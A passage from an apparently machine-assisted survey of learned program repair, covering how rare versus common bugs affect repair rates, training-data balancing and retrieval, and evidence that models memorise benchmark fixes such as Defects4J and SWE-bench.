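Prenner and Robbes classed a name as rare if it occurred at most 50 times in the training set and common if it occurred at least 500 times. Repairs succeeded less often the farther the bug was from the nearest use of the name, and the drop was steeper for rare names. The researchers suggest that the model can recall a common name from training but has to find a rare one in the code it receives.

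If so, better context should make up for a lack of training examples. Prenner and Robbes tested this by adding names to the input. The first results column below covers bugs that need at least one new name, and the second covers bugs where a needed name lies outside the 30 lines around the fault.

| Input | Needs a new name | Name outside the 30 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 surrounding lines | 34.2% | 18.7% |
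| The same, plus names chosen by a second model | 37.5% | 24.6% |
| Much more surrounding code | 40.4% | 27.6% |
| The correct names from the developer's fix | 69.3% | 65.2% |

The last row gives only an upper limit, but it shows that many failures came from missing names. Even with the right names, the model failed to reproduce nearly a third of the fixes.

Adding the correct names still helped when they were mixed with many irrelevant ones. For each correct name found in the file, the researchers added 20 random names from the same file, and the model still repaired 44.7% of the bugs in the first results column. A search tool can therefore be useful even if it returns many irrelevant names, as long as it finds the right one.

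### Rare security flaws and rare edits

*Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares VulRepair with the newer VulMaster. Both systems build on CodeT5 and repair security flaws in C and C++. VulRepair reproduced the developers' fix for 10.2% of the flaws and VulMaster for 20.0%. When the researchers split the test flaws into two halves by how common their CWE type was, VulRepair did worse on the less common types, while VulMaster did about equally well on both halves.

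Several features of VulMaster might help with rare types. It takes in longer functions, and its input includes a description of the flaw type and examples from the CWE catalogue, with fixes written by ChatGPT. It also adds examples from closely related types, so it can use what developers know about a more common flaw to repair a rare one. However, removing all the CWE information lowered VulMaster's overall score only from 20.0% to 18.9%, while removing its earlier training on ordinary bug fixes lowered it to 13.6%. The researchers did not repeat these tests separately for common and rare types, so the reason for VulMaster's more even results is unclear.

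An earlier study by the same group, *The Devil is in the Tails* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2023), examined three programming tasks and found large differences between common and rare cases. It used "head" for the most common labels that together make up half of a dataset, and "tail" for the rest. The head contained 6 of the 113 CWE types in a dataset of security patches, and 272 of the 42,825 different small edits in a dataset of code revisions. The table gives CodeT5's scores.

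| Task | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a sequence of library calls | 51.5% | 38.8% |
| Revise code after a reviewer's comment | 24.6% | 8.1% |
| Identify the type of a security flaw | 81.6% | 50.7% |

Across all the models and tasks, scores were 23% to 72% lower on the tail than on the head. The paper describes the models as 30% to 254% "worse" on the tail, but those percentages measure how much higher the head scores were than the tail scores, which is why they can exceed 100%.

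Only the second task resembles program repair. In one example, a reviewer wanted a method's access level changed from `public` to `protected`. The model deleted `public`, an edit with 565 examples in the dataset, but did not insert `protected`, an edit with 79 examples.

The method used to rank these revisions may exaggerate the effect of rarity. Each revision's score is the sum of 1 divided by the frequency of each small edit it contains, and revisions with higher scores went into the tail. A revision with 20 edits that each appear 1,000 times scores 0.02, so it counts as rarer than a revision with a single edit that appears 100 times, which scores 0.01. Long revisions are therefore more likely to end up in the tail, and longer changes are harder to write whether or not they are rare.

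In the third task, each patch has only one flaw type, so length does not affect the grouping. Zhou and colleagues found that models scored 39% to 61% higher on the head in this task. This is good evidence that frequency matters for recognising a flaw, which is easier than repairing it. The study also tested only CodeBERT, CodeT5 and systems built on them, which are small and old by current standards.

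### Changing the training data

Comparing common and rare bugs can't separate the effect of frequency from other differences between them. In *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) come closer to a causal test because they changed the training data and kept the test bugs the same. Their model repaired Python code with syntax errors.

They first trained the model on artificial errors, which they made by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing one to three tokens in working code. It repaired 62.0% of 15,055 real errors. They then repeated the following cycle twice:

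1. Apply the repair model to real broken code and keep the repairs that the parser accepts.
2. Use these pairs of broken and repaired code to train a second model that breaks working code in realistic ways.
3. Apply this second model to working code and keep the results that the parser rejects.
4. Train the repair model on the examples from steps 1 and 3.

| Error | Before | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
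| Missing colon | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Unclosed parenthesis, not nested | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| Unclosed parenthesis, nested | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Wrong indentation | 39.4% | 85.9% |
| Redundant pair of parentheses | 13.8% | 89.4% |
| All errors | 62.0% | 90.5% |

Random changes easily remove a colon, so the original, artificial training data already contained plenty of missing colons, and new examples made no difference. But a random change would almost never add a matching pair of parentheses in the right two places. Repair improved most on the error types that the artificial data covered poorly.

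When Yasunaga and Liang continued training on artificial errors alone for the same number of cycles, accuracy reached only about 63%, so the improvement did not come from extra training. With a tenth of the real broken code, about 2,300 examples, accuracy still reached 86.7%.

The method improved results less on a set of C programs written by students, from 66.1% to 71.7%. The original model for that test had trained on artificial errors designed to imitate common human mistakes, so the new examples probably added less.

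This result is the strongest evidence here that changing the training examples changes which errors a model can repair. It does not isolate the effect of frequency, because the new examples were also more realistic. For instance, programmers often leave out a parenthesis in nested code, while random deletion removes parentheses anywhere. The result also covers only syntax errors. A repair counted as a success if the parser accepted it and it changed fewer than five tokens, so the repaired program might still do the wrong thing.

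The cycle is also limited because the model learns from repairs that already work, so it must repair at least a few errors of a given type at the start. Redundant parentheses met this condition, with 13.8% repaired, but an error type that the model never repaired would supply no examples in step 1.

### Common flaws that models fail to repair

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair*, collected 10,649 functions with security flaws and their fixes in seven programming languages. They fine-tuned a model on 7,448 of these functions and added three similar past fixes to each prompt. They call the model GPT-4o, but the version number in the study belongs to the older GPT-4. The model reproduced the developer's fix exactly for 28.7% of the 2,142 test functions. The table gives its results for some of the flaw types.

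| Flaw | Test functions | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 252 | 41% |
| Improper authentication | 129 | 72% |
| Path traversal | 85 | 20% |
| Out-of-bounds write | 76 | 16% |
| Out-of-bounds read | 44 | 0% |
| Infinite loop | 16 | 0% |
| Race condition | 11 | 45% |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 11 | 64% |

The researchers split the functions between training and testing at random, so the training set probably had around 150 out-of-bounds reads (where a program reads memory beyond the end of a buffer) and around 40 race conditions. Yet the model repaired five of the 11 race conditions in the test set and none of the 44 out-of-bounds reads.

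Out-of-bounds reads occur mainly in C and C++, and the model did worse in those two languages than in the others. A lack of training examples does not fully explain this. The training set had 959 functions in C++ and 159 in C#, but the model repaired 13.8% of the C++ test functions and 23.4% of the C# ones. (The C# figure comes from only 47 functions.)

Repair success may depend more on how often a model has seen the same edit than on how often it has seen the same type of flaw. CodeT5, a much smaller model, repaired 64% of the improper authentication flaws but only 14% of the whole test set. These flaws make up 6% of the test functions and about 27% of CodeT5's successes, possibly because many of them needed almost the same fix and the random split put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Wang and colleagues removed functions that also appeared in two older datasets, but they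 do not report how similar the remaining fixes were to one another.

Out-of-bounds reads are less likely to share a fix, because each buffer has its own size and place where the program should check it. This would also fit the older result in the previous section, where models did badly on the most common type of flaw, improper handling of memory bounds. To test the idea, researchers would have to count similar edits within each flaw type, but these studies count only the types.

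### Other differences between common and rare fixes

The fixes that developers make most often, such as correcting an operator, may also be the easiest to write. In the TFix results, successful repairs tended to involve shorter code than failed ones. A fair comparison would match common and rare fixes by length and by the information they require, but none of the studies of common and rare bugs above does this.

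The way researchers measure success can add to the difference in repair rates between common and rare errors. A rare problem may have several good solutions, but most of these studies accept only the developer's exact fix. Wang and colleagues also checked whether RAP-Gen's patches removed the reported TFix error without introducing another. By that measure, RAP-Gen succeeded on 78.8% of a large subset, compared with its exact-match score of about 54%. The researchers do not give these results by error type, so it is unclear whether exact matching penalises rare types more.

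The biggest gap in the evidence is that these studies count examples only in the fine-tuning data, not in the data used for pretraining, the general training a model receives before it is fine-tuned for repair. CodeT5 was pretrained on 8.3 million functions from GitHub, and later models have trained on far more code. Nobody knows how many fixes of each kind those collections contain, so an error type with ten examples in TFix could be common in the pretraining data.

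Pretraining can supply some of this knowledge. The RAP-Gen paper cites a test on 200 TFix bugs in which Codex, without fine-tuning on that dataset, matched 46% of the developers' fixes, compared with 59% for a fine-tuned T5 model. In the study of seven languages, the fine-tuning data contained no TypeScript, but the GPT model reproduced 28.6% of the fixes for 119 TypeScript flaws. VulMaster, fine-tuned on the same seven languages, reproduced 5.9%. Pretraining had probably prepared the GPT model for TypeScript, which is common in public code and closely related to JavaScript.

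For large models, the number of fine-tuning examples may therefore be a poor measure of how familiar a fix is. It is a better measure for small models such as CodeT5, which provide most of the evidence about frequency.

### Giving rare examples more weight

The simplest remedy is to give rare examples more weight during training. In the example with 301 identical bugs, counting fix B 300 times would give both fixes a probability of one half. If the model had no other information, it would then be right less often, because it would propose B half the time although B is right in only one of the 301 cases. Extra weight changes the prior but adds no information about when the rare fix applies.

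In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Zhou and colleagues tested two such methods from image recognition. One, focal loss, gives more weight to examples where the model has low confidence, many of which are rare. In its usual form, it multiplies an example's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. An example with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

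Focal loss lowered every score on the two tasks that involve writing code. CodeT5's score on code revision fell from 16.1% to 13.5% overall, and from 8.1% to 6.5% on the tail. The other method works only when each example has a single label, so the researchers used it only for identifying flaw types. On that task, the two methods raised overall scores by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points, except that focal loss lowered one system's score. The largest gain on the tail was 3.8 points.

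Zhou and colleagues suggest that these methods fail to use the relationships between labels. In image recognition, labels such as "plane" and "cart" are largely unrelated, but two neighbouring types of security flaw may need similar fixes. One way to use this similarity is to draw on examples from related flaw types, as VulMaster does.

### Balancing the training data

Another option is to collect a similar number of examples for every type of error. In *BitsAI-Fix*, Li, Long and colleagues (2025) did this for a system used at ByteDance to repair lint errors, which are a static analyser's warnings about suspicious code and breaches of coding rules. They spread 20,000 training examples in Go evenly over 198 types of error, or about 100 for each type.

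Qwen2.5-Coder-32B repaired 53.8% of 2,271 test cases without further training, 65.5% after fine-tuning and 84.7% after reinforcement learning. A repair counted as successful if the code compiled and the lint tool no longer gave the warning.

Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on unbalanced data, so we can't tell whether balance caused these gains. They also do not report accuracy by type of error. The reward may explain much of the improvement. For most training examples, any patch that compiled and removed the warning could receive the full reward, so the model did not have to imitate the most common fix. When the reward also penalized unnecessary edits, the share of cases with redundant changes fell from 7.6% to 1.7%.

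The BuggyMLE experiment in an earlier section compared training mixtures of varying difficulty and found that a range of difficulties worked best, but it did not vary how common each kind of bug was.

Balancing the training data also requires enough examples of every error type. ByteDance could find them because its lint tool automatically labels errors across a huge codebase. Logic errors have no such labels, and if developers have needed a fix only once, there aren't a hundred different examples of it to train on.

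### Showing the model similar fixes

Retrieval adds information to the prompt without changing the training frequencies. RAP-Gen searches its training set for the past bug most similar to the new one, then gives the model that bug and its fix. It measures similarity by adding two scores. The first is based on shared words and gives more weight to unusual ones. The second compares CodeT5's numerical representations of the code.

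In the earlier example with the missing record, a past fix that replaced `get` with `load` would raise the odds of the right patch, as the helpful comment does. A similarity search can find such a fix even if the training set contains only one, because it doesn't rank fixes higher just for being common.

In one TFix case, a loop over an object's properties also picked up inherited properties. Without retrieval, the model rewrote the loop incorrectly. RAP-Gen found a past fix that added a `hasOwnProperty` check to a similar loop, and the model made the same change. The table shows how often the model's first patch matched the developer's fix.

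| Past fix in the input | TFix | Short Java functions | Longer Java functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| Chosen at random | 53.0% | 21.3% | 13.5% |
| Most similar | 54.2% | 24.8% | 15.8% |

Adding a random fix to the input slightly lowered success, so the gain from retrieval came from relevant information, not just a longer input. The gain on TFix was small, perhaps because its inputs already included an error message describing the problem. The Java functions came with neither an error message nor the location of the fault. The study does not compare results with and without retrieval for each type of error, so it is unclear whether rare types benefited most.

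Retrieval appeared to help much more in the study of seven languages. Without examples, the GPT model reproduced 0.3% of the developers' fixes. With three similar past fixes, it reproduced 26.9%, compared with 7.2% after fine-tuning without examples. Much of this gain may come from learning what the expected answer looks like, because exact matching counts a sound repair in a different style as a failure. If the dataset contains near-copies, some of the retrieved fixes would also have been almost identical to the answer. For out-of-bounds reads, the model succeeded in only one of 44 cases with the three examples.

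Information about the failing program may be more useful than fixes from other programs. In the earlier comparison, DebugRepair, which prints a program's values as it runs, repaired more bugs than ReinFix, which searches for ingredients and similar past fixes. The tools also differ in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the value of runtime information. For rare bugs, though, runtime values have a clear advantage, because a tool can collect them even if nobody has made a similar fix.

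## Remembered fixes and inflated benchmark scores

A model trained on thousands of corrected loop conditions may be able to repair a loop it has never seen, but it may also simply repeat the developer's fix for a particular bug if that fix was in its training data. Both count as successes on a benchmark, though only the first ability helps with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

The difference can be stated exactly. Let D be a model's training data, and D′ the same data without one particular fix and all its copies. The contribution of recall to repairing that bug is

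P(correct patch | trained on D) − P(correct patch | trained on D′).

If a model that saw a bug's fix in training repairs the bug 70% of the time, and would repair it 50% of the time without having seen the fix, recall adds 20 percentage points. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model without the fix, which is too expensive to do for every bug, so researchers look for indirect signs of recall.

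### How fixes get into training data

Contamination, also called data leakage, occurs when a model's training data includes test bugs or their fixes. It is hard to avoid when the bugs come from public projects. Once a developer commits a fix, every later version of the file contains it, and so do projects that copy the file. Benchmark creators then publish the faulty and fixed versions together, and papers and blog posts may discuss them.

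Filters that remove exact copies of whole files miss much of the overlap between training data and benchmarks. Renzullo and colleagues give the example of several projects that adapt the same answer from the programming forum Stack Overflow, so that similar functions appear in otherwise different files. CURE, an early neural repair tool, was instead trained on Java projects as they stood before 2006, because the benchmark bugs dated from 2007 onwards. People who use a commercial model don't have this option, since they usually can't see its training data.

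### Familiarity with benchmark files

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, measured how familiar nine open models were with the fixed files from five benchmarks. They compared these with files from 2024 GitHub projects, which the models had probably not seen. They calculated the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, which is low for familiar text, and checked how often a model predicted the next five tokens of a file exactly.

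The table shows the Java results for CodeGen, a model from 2022, and the newer Llama 3.1 70B.

| Files | CodeGen, NLL | CodeGen, five tokens right | Llama 3.1, NLL | Llama 3.1, five tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 0.15 | 82% | 0.53 | 51% |
| GitBug-Java | 0.58 | 55% | 0.67 | 45% |
| Projects from 2024 | 0.85 | 48% | 1.03 | 41% |

An NLL of 0.15 means that CodeGen assigned each token of the Defects4J files a typical probability of e^−0.15, or 86%. For the new projects, the figure was 43%. NLL values for CodeGen and Llama are not directly comparable because they divide text into tokens differently, but both models had their lowest NLL on Defects4J.

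CodeGen had clearly memorised some of these files. Given the start of a repaired function from the Apache Commons Lang library, it reproduced the developers' next 12 lines exactly, including a comment. Llama 3.1 showed much weaker signs of memorisation, which Ramos and colleagues attribute to its far larger training set.

A benchmark's release year doesn't reliably show whether a model has seen its bugs. SWE-bench Lite came out after CodeGen, yet CodeGen's negative log-likelihood (NLL) on it was only 0.38, because the projects were already public and some of the fixes date from 2017.

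These measurements cover whole files, while a fix often changes only a line or two. A model trained on only the faulty version would also assign a low NLL to the fixed file. Low NLL therefore shows that the training data probably included some version of the file, which may not have been the fixed one.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* describes a related test in which models had to name the faulty file from the issue text alone. They were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on projects outside SWE-bench. The gap also suggests familiarity with the projects, but a model could know where code is in a well-known project without remembering the bug's fix.

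### When a patch matches the developer's exactly

Another approach tests for memorisation statistically. The researcher assumes that the model has not memorised a fix, then checks whether it produces an output that would be very unlikely under that assumption. If it does, the researcher rejects the assumption.

An exact copy of the developer's patch may be a sign that the model remembered the fix. A 2025 study that looked for such copies on Defects4J found that 79% of GPT-3.5's correct patches and 87% of CodeLlama-7B's matched the developer's text exactly. But an exact match is convincing evidence only if the fix is hard to guess. Programming languages have about six comparison operators, so a model that corrects `<` to `<=` will often match the developer without having seen the fix.

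The same researchers then changed the faulty code so much that the original fix should no longer have been correct. GPT-3.5 still gave the original fix for 82% of bugs, and CodeLlama-7B for 88%. This is stronger evidence that the models were repeating fixes they remembered.

Even so, the answer may come from a common pattern rather than one remembered fix. Suppose a researcher rewrites the binary search from the first section so that `hi` starts at `len(a)` and later becomes `mid` instead of `mid - 1`. The correct condition is now `lo < hi`, and `lo <= hi` can make the program read past the end of the list. A model might still write `lo <= hi` because many published binary searches contain it.

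### Rewriting the faulty code

A semantics-preserving transformation changes the form of a program but not its behaviour. Here is the faulty binary search after a researcher has renamed the function and its variables and swapped the two sides of each comparison:

```python
def locate(items, target):
    left = 0
    right = len(items) - 1
    while right > left:            # should read: while right >= left
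        middle = (left + right) // 2
        if target == items[middle]:
            return middle
        if target > items[middle]:
            left = middle + 1
        else:
            right = middle - 1
    return -1
```

If a buggy program is rewritten so that the bug stays the same and is just as easy to explain, a model that can work out the fix from the code should repair both versions equally often. One that relies on having seen the original text may fail on the new version.

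De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, ran this test with seven models. They used nine transformations, chosen because people had judged the resulting code natural:

- renaming functions, parameters or local variables
- turning `for` loops into `while` loops
- reversing an `if` and its `else`
- nesting an `else if` inside an `else`
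- swapping the two sides of an equality test or of another comparison
- writing `i += 1` instead of `i++`

The researchers prompted each model ten times with the original faulty function and ten times with the rewritten one. Each prompt also included the function's documentation, a failing test and the stack trace. The three commercial models wrote five patches per prompt and the four open ones wrote one. A prompt counted as a success if at least one patch passed all the tests, so these figures include some overfitting patches.

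The table gives the average success rate per prompt on Defects4J. For each model, it includes only bugs that the model solved at least once in their original form.

| Model | Bugs | Original | Rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
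| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |

All seven drops are statistically significant, and the repair rates for some bugs changed sharply. Claude repaired one bug in the HTML library jsoup in all ten attempts with the original code and in none with the rewritten code.

The way De Koning and colleagues selected the bugs exaggerates the drops, especially for weak models. Suppose that a model has a 6.1% chance of solving each bug, whichever version it sees. In ten attempts, it will solve some bugs at least once by luck. If the researchers keep only those bugs, the average success rate on the original code will be

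0.061 / (1 − 0.939¹⁰) = 13.1%,

while the rate on the rewritten code will still be 6.1%. Those figures are very close to StarCoder2's, so its drop may be almost entirely due to selection. The effect is much smaller for a model such as Claude, which solved most of its bugs in most attempts.

The commercial models' extra patches probably made their drops look smaller. If the chance that a single patch passes falls from 60% to 50%, the chance that at least one of five independent patches passes falls only from 99% to 97%.

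De Koning and colleagues also tested the three commercial models on GitBug-Java, whose bugs are from 2023.

| Model | Bugs | Original | Rewritten | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% | −8.7 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The lack of a consistent drop on newer bugs is consistent with recall explaining the drops on Defects4J, but the samples are very small, and GPT-4o-mini's drop was larger on the newer bugs than on Defects4J. The bugs may not have been new to the models either, since they date from January to October 2023 and, according to the paper, the models' training data ends in October or around November of that year.

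### Larger drops on familiar code

If recall causes the drops, they should be larger for files that are more familiar to a model. De Koning and colleagues sorted the bugs into five groups by the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the original file, where a lower NLL suggests a more familiar file. They did this only for the four open models, because the necessary probabilities are not available for commercial models. For all four, the average drop was largest in the most familiar group.

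They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between NLL and the change in success for the more familiar half of the bugs. A positive value means that success fell further on more familiar files.

| Model | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.047 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.049 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.40 | 0.080 |

The correlations are all in the same direction, but only Gemma's is strong evidence by itself. With four tests, a strict correction for chance findings would require a p-value below 0.0125. Many of the files that Gemma had memorized best came from two older Defects4J projects, Lang and Math, and its success fell sharply on both.

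For Gemma, Mistral and StarCoder2, the drop grew again in the least familiar group. Recall cannot explain this increase, because the models were least likely to remember anything in that group. De Koning and colleagues suggest that models are uncertain about unfamiliar code, so small changes easily alter their answers.

### Why Defects4J-Trans found a larger drop

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, found what looks like a far larger effect. They rewrote 438 Defects4J bugs to create Defects4J-Trans and tested 11 open models with up to 34 billion parameters. The average number of bugs with a correct patch fell by 49%, from 78 on the original bugs to 40 on the rewritten ones.

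Much of the contrast comes from how the two papers express the change. The 49% is relative to the original number of repairs. As a share of all 438 bugs, success fell from 17.9% to 9.0%, or about 9 points, which is within the range that De Koning and colleagues found. Their relative drops range from 6% for GPT-4o to 56% for StarCoder2, with Llama 3.1 at 46%. The small open models therefore did badly in both studies, but only one study included the strong commercial models.

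The rewriting was also harsher in Defects4J-Trans. Li and colleagues applied all five of their transformations to every function where possible. One inserted up to three blocks of code that never runs, such as `if (false) {...}`. Another replaced conditions with double negatives, such as `if (!(!(condition)))`. Programmers rarely write such code, and the models often edited the dead code or the negatives instead of the bug, which is better evidence that the changes distracted them than that they could no longer recall the fix.

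The standard prompt also lacked a failing test, containing only two example repairs and the faulty function. When Li and colleagues replaced the examples with a failing test and its error message, the four models they retested repaired 58 rewritten bugs on average, up from 32. When they used a bug report instead of the test and error message, the average rose to 68. With the standard prompt, the same models had repaired 75 of the original bugs.

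Li and colleagues think that larger models overfit more to the original dataset, because the performance of two models with 33 billion parameters dropped more than that of their 6.7-billion-parameter versions. The drops were 52% versus 43% in one pair and 57% versus 52% in the other. But the largest model in the study, with 34 billion parameters, had the smallest drop, at 38%.

### Recall or brittleness

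A model may fail on rewritten code because the code no longer matches a bug it memorised, or because the model is brittle, meaning that harmless changes in wording or layout can make it fail. Brittleness should also lower its performance on rewritten versions of bugs that were not in its training data.

In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) tested this with 164 short Java programs into which researchers had inserted bugs by hand. These bugs are less likely than those in Defects4J to be in training data. Rabbi and Yang applied eight transformations and tested five small repair models, which were given the faulty line and generated ten patches per bug.

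Renaming a single local variable lowered the models' repair rates by 50% to 57%. CodeT5-base's rate, for example, fell from 24.8% to 12.3%. Renaming the method lowered repair rates by only 3% to 8%, and renaming a parameter made little difference. Adding a block to catch errors lowered them by 10% to 43%.

The published success rates appear to contain an arithmetic error. One test set has a reported score of 12.5%, or one eighth, which is impossible with its seven bugs. All the scores are consistent with dividing the number of repaired bugs by the total number of bugs plus the number repaired. If the scores were calculated this way, the number of bugs CodeT5-base repaired fell from 33 to 14 out of 100, and the drops from renaming a variable were 58% to 63%.

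Either way, a model can lose half its success on bugs it probably never saw, so a drop on rewritten Defects4J bugs is not enough to show that a model remembered the fixes. But the five models are small and old, and stronger models may be less brittle. The link with NLL and the results on GitBug-Java are better evidence that models remember fixes, though neither is conclusive.

The Defects4J bug Lang-43 is in a function that reads quoted text. When the function reaches a quotation mark, it adds the mark to its output but does not move to the next character, so it adds the same mark repeatedly until memory runs out. The developers fixed this by adding one line, `next(pos);`.

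Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in seven of ten attempts with the original function, although it misidentified the cause of the bug every time. In six attempts, it added the missing step in the right place without explaining why. With the rewritten function, it gave the same wrong diagnosis, changed that part of the code only once and never passed the tests. The most natural explanation for a correct line that contradicts the model's own diagnosis is that the model remembered the fix, although what a model says about a patch may not reflect how it chose it.

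Rewriting can also fail to reveal recall. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* compares two versions of the model Olmo-3-32B, one trained on certain Python code and one not. This is close to the comparison of D and D′ above, although the exposed version also had other additional training. The exposed version showed clear signs of reproducing the logic of that code, beyond what a comparison of the text would detect. If a model has memorized the logic of a fix, renaming a few variables may not stop it from recalling the fix. The size of a drop in score therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper bound on how much recall contributed.

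### Models also reproduce known bugs

Public project histories contain both the faulty code and its fix, so a model can remember the bug too. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code preceding the faulty line in each of 546 Defects4J bugs and asked them to continue. GPT-4o wrote the developers' fixed line in 151 cases and the original faulty line in 152. It also wrote 32 lines that were closer to the faulty version than to the fixed one. The exact historical bug therefore made up 83% of its faulty completions, compared with 15% for Gemma-7B.

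This was a completion task, and the prompt did not mention a bug. Some faulty lines are also the lines anyone would expect next, which is why the developers wrote them. In one example, a program reads the outlines of two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, but mistakenly uses `p1` twice. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake, possibly by repeating the nearby code.

*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) separates these explanations better because it checks whether the faulty or fixed version was in the training data. Neither was for 67% of the examples, yet the models still wrote faulty lines far more often than fixed ones. They did so even more when the bug was in the training data, while having the fix there helped only slightly. Even so, much of the problem seems to come from faulty lines that fit the surrounding code.

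For repair, this means that contamination does not always raise scores. A model that remembers the faulty version may see nothing wrong with it.

### Testing on bugs newer than the training data

The simplest safeguard is to test a model on bugs that developers fixed after its training data ends. Such a benchmark becomes outdated quickly, since the next model may train on its answers. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* that SWE-bench and its variants had not changed since their release. Their alternative, SWE-bench-Live, collects tasks automatically, with monthly updates planned. It grew from 1,319 tasks in May 2025 to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects in June.

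*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a similar system that also standardises the tests. It runs the whole benchmark five times and uses the same simple agent and prompts for every model. This shared setup removes some of the advantage a developer can gain by building a special agent for its own model.

Scores on these fresh tasks are much lower than on SWE-bench Verified. The table's January and February 2026 results come from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* and an earlier AI-Radar article, and its SWE-bench Verified scores come from Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results.

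| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January | SWE-rebench, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | not given | 62.3% |

The three models score almost equally on the older benchmark, but MiniMax M2.5 is 8 to 10 points behind the other two on the February tasks. Contamination may have raised its older score more than theirs. It may also depend more on a particular agent or prompt, and the February tasks may be harder. GPT-5.2 ran with a medium reasoning setting on SWE-rebench, which may differ from the setting used for its 80.0% score.

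The monthly results also vary too much to measure contamination precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 51.7% in January to 65.3% in February, although the model had not changed. January had only 48 tasks and February had 57. With 57 tasks, chance differences in difficulty can give a score a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Running each task five times does not remove this uncertainty, because the tasks are the same in every run. According to AI Productivity, the February update also changed the test conditions by removing a limit of 80 steps per task and some worked demonstrations.

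A better comparison would use two models whose training data ends at different times. Suppose models A and B attempt the same tasks from spring and autumn. A's training data ends before spring, and B's ends between spring and autumn. In this hypothetical example, A scores 50% on the spring tasks and 45% on the autumn tasks, while B scores 65% and 50%. The autumn tasks are probably harder, since A had seen neither set. B's score drops by 10 points more than A's, and this difference is an estimate of how much B gained from training on data that included the spring fixes. The estimate assumes that the harder tasks affect both models equally, and it would need several hundred tasks from each period to be reliable.

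The need for fresh tasks has grown as scores on the old ones approach 100%. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% and at least seven other models above 93%. At that level, the benchmark can barely distinguish the leading models, whether they remember the fixes or work them out.

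## Repair in unfamiliar bug types, languages and domains

A bug that developers fixed last week is new to a model, but it may come from a popular project written in a familiar language such as Python, and the fix may be an ordinary null check. Fixing such a bug is weak evidence of how well the model would handle a language it has rarely seen, or a program that engineers draw as a diagram.

### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

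| What is unfamiliar | Example | What a clean test requires |
|---|---|---|
| The project | a company's private code | bugs from projects with no copies in the training data, matched with similar bugs from well-known projects |
| The language | Ruby, for a model trained mostly on Python | the same bugs in both languages, with the same tests |
| The repair category | adding a missing `continue` to a loop, for a model that has never seen this fix | two copies of the model, one trained without this category and one without an equal number of other fixes |
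| The domain | a controller drawn as states and arrows | the same fault as text and as a diagram, with the same access to test results |

Each test needs a comparison because unfamiliar bugs may also be harder to fix. Suppose that a model trained without the `continue` fixes repairs 35% of the bugs that need one, while an otherwise identical model trained without an equal number of other fixes repairs 60%. Removing the `continue` fixes then lowers the repair rate by 25 percentage points. Both models would still have seen `continue` in working code, so this test measures knowledge of a repair rather than of the language.

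### Thirteen models in four languages

*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (Campos, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on real bugs in Java, JavaScript, Python and PHP. The models answered a single prompt and received no feedback. They generated about 195,000 patches, and a patch counted as successful if it passed the tests.

The first experiment used 547 single-hunk bugs, and the prompt contained only the faulty function. A different model repaired the most bugs in each language. The highest repair rates with one patch per bug were 22.7% for Java (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 18.4% for PHP (a distilled version of DeepSeek R1), 14.5% for JavaScript (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 12.5% for Python (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Campos and colleagues conclude that current models do not generalise well across languages.

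Their second experiment makes that conclusion seem less certain. They used 100 bugs per language, including some that needed changes in several places within one function, and added the failing test and its error message to the prompt. The table shows how often a single patch passed for three of the six models.

| Model | Prompt | Java | JavaScript | PHP | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | function only | 19.0% | 8.4% | 14.1% | 5.9% |
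| | with failing test | 45.3% | 42.4% | 39.1% | 29.2% |
| o3-mini | function only | 15.0% | 6.3% | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| | with failing test | 48.5% | 51.4% | 45.0% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled | function only | 17.2% | 7.7% | 17.5% | 6.3% |
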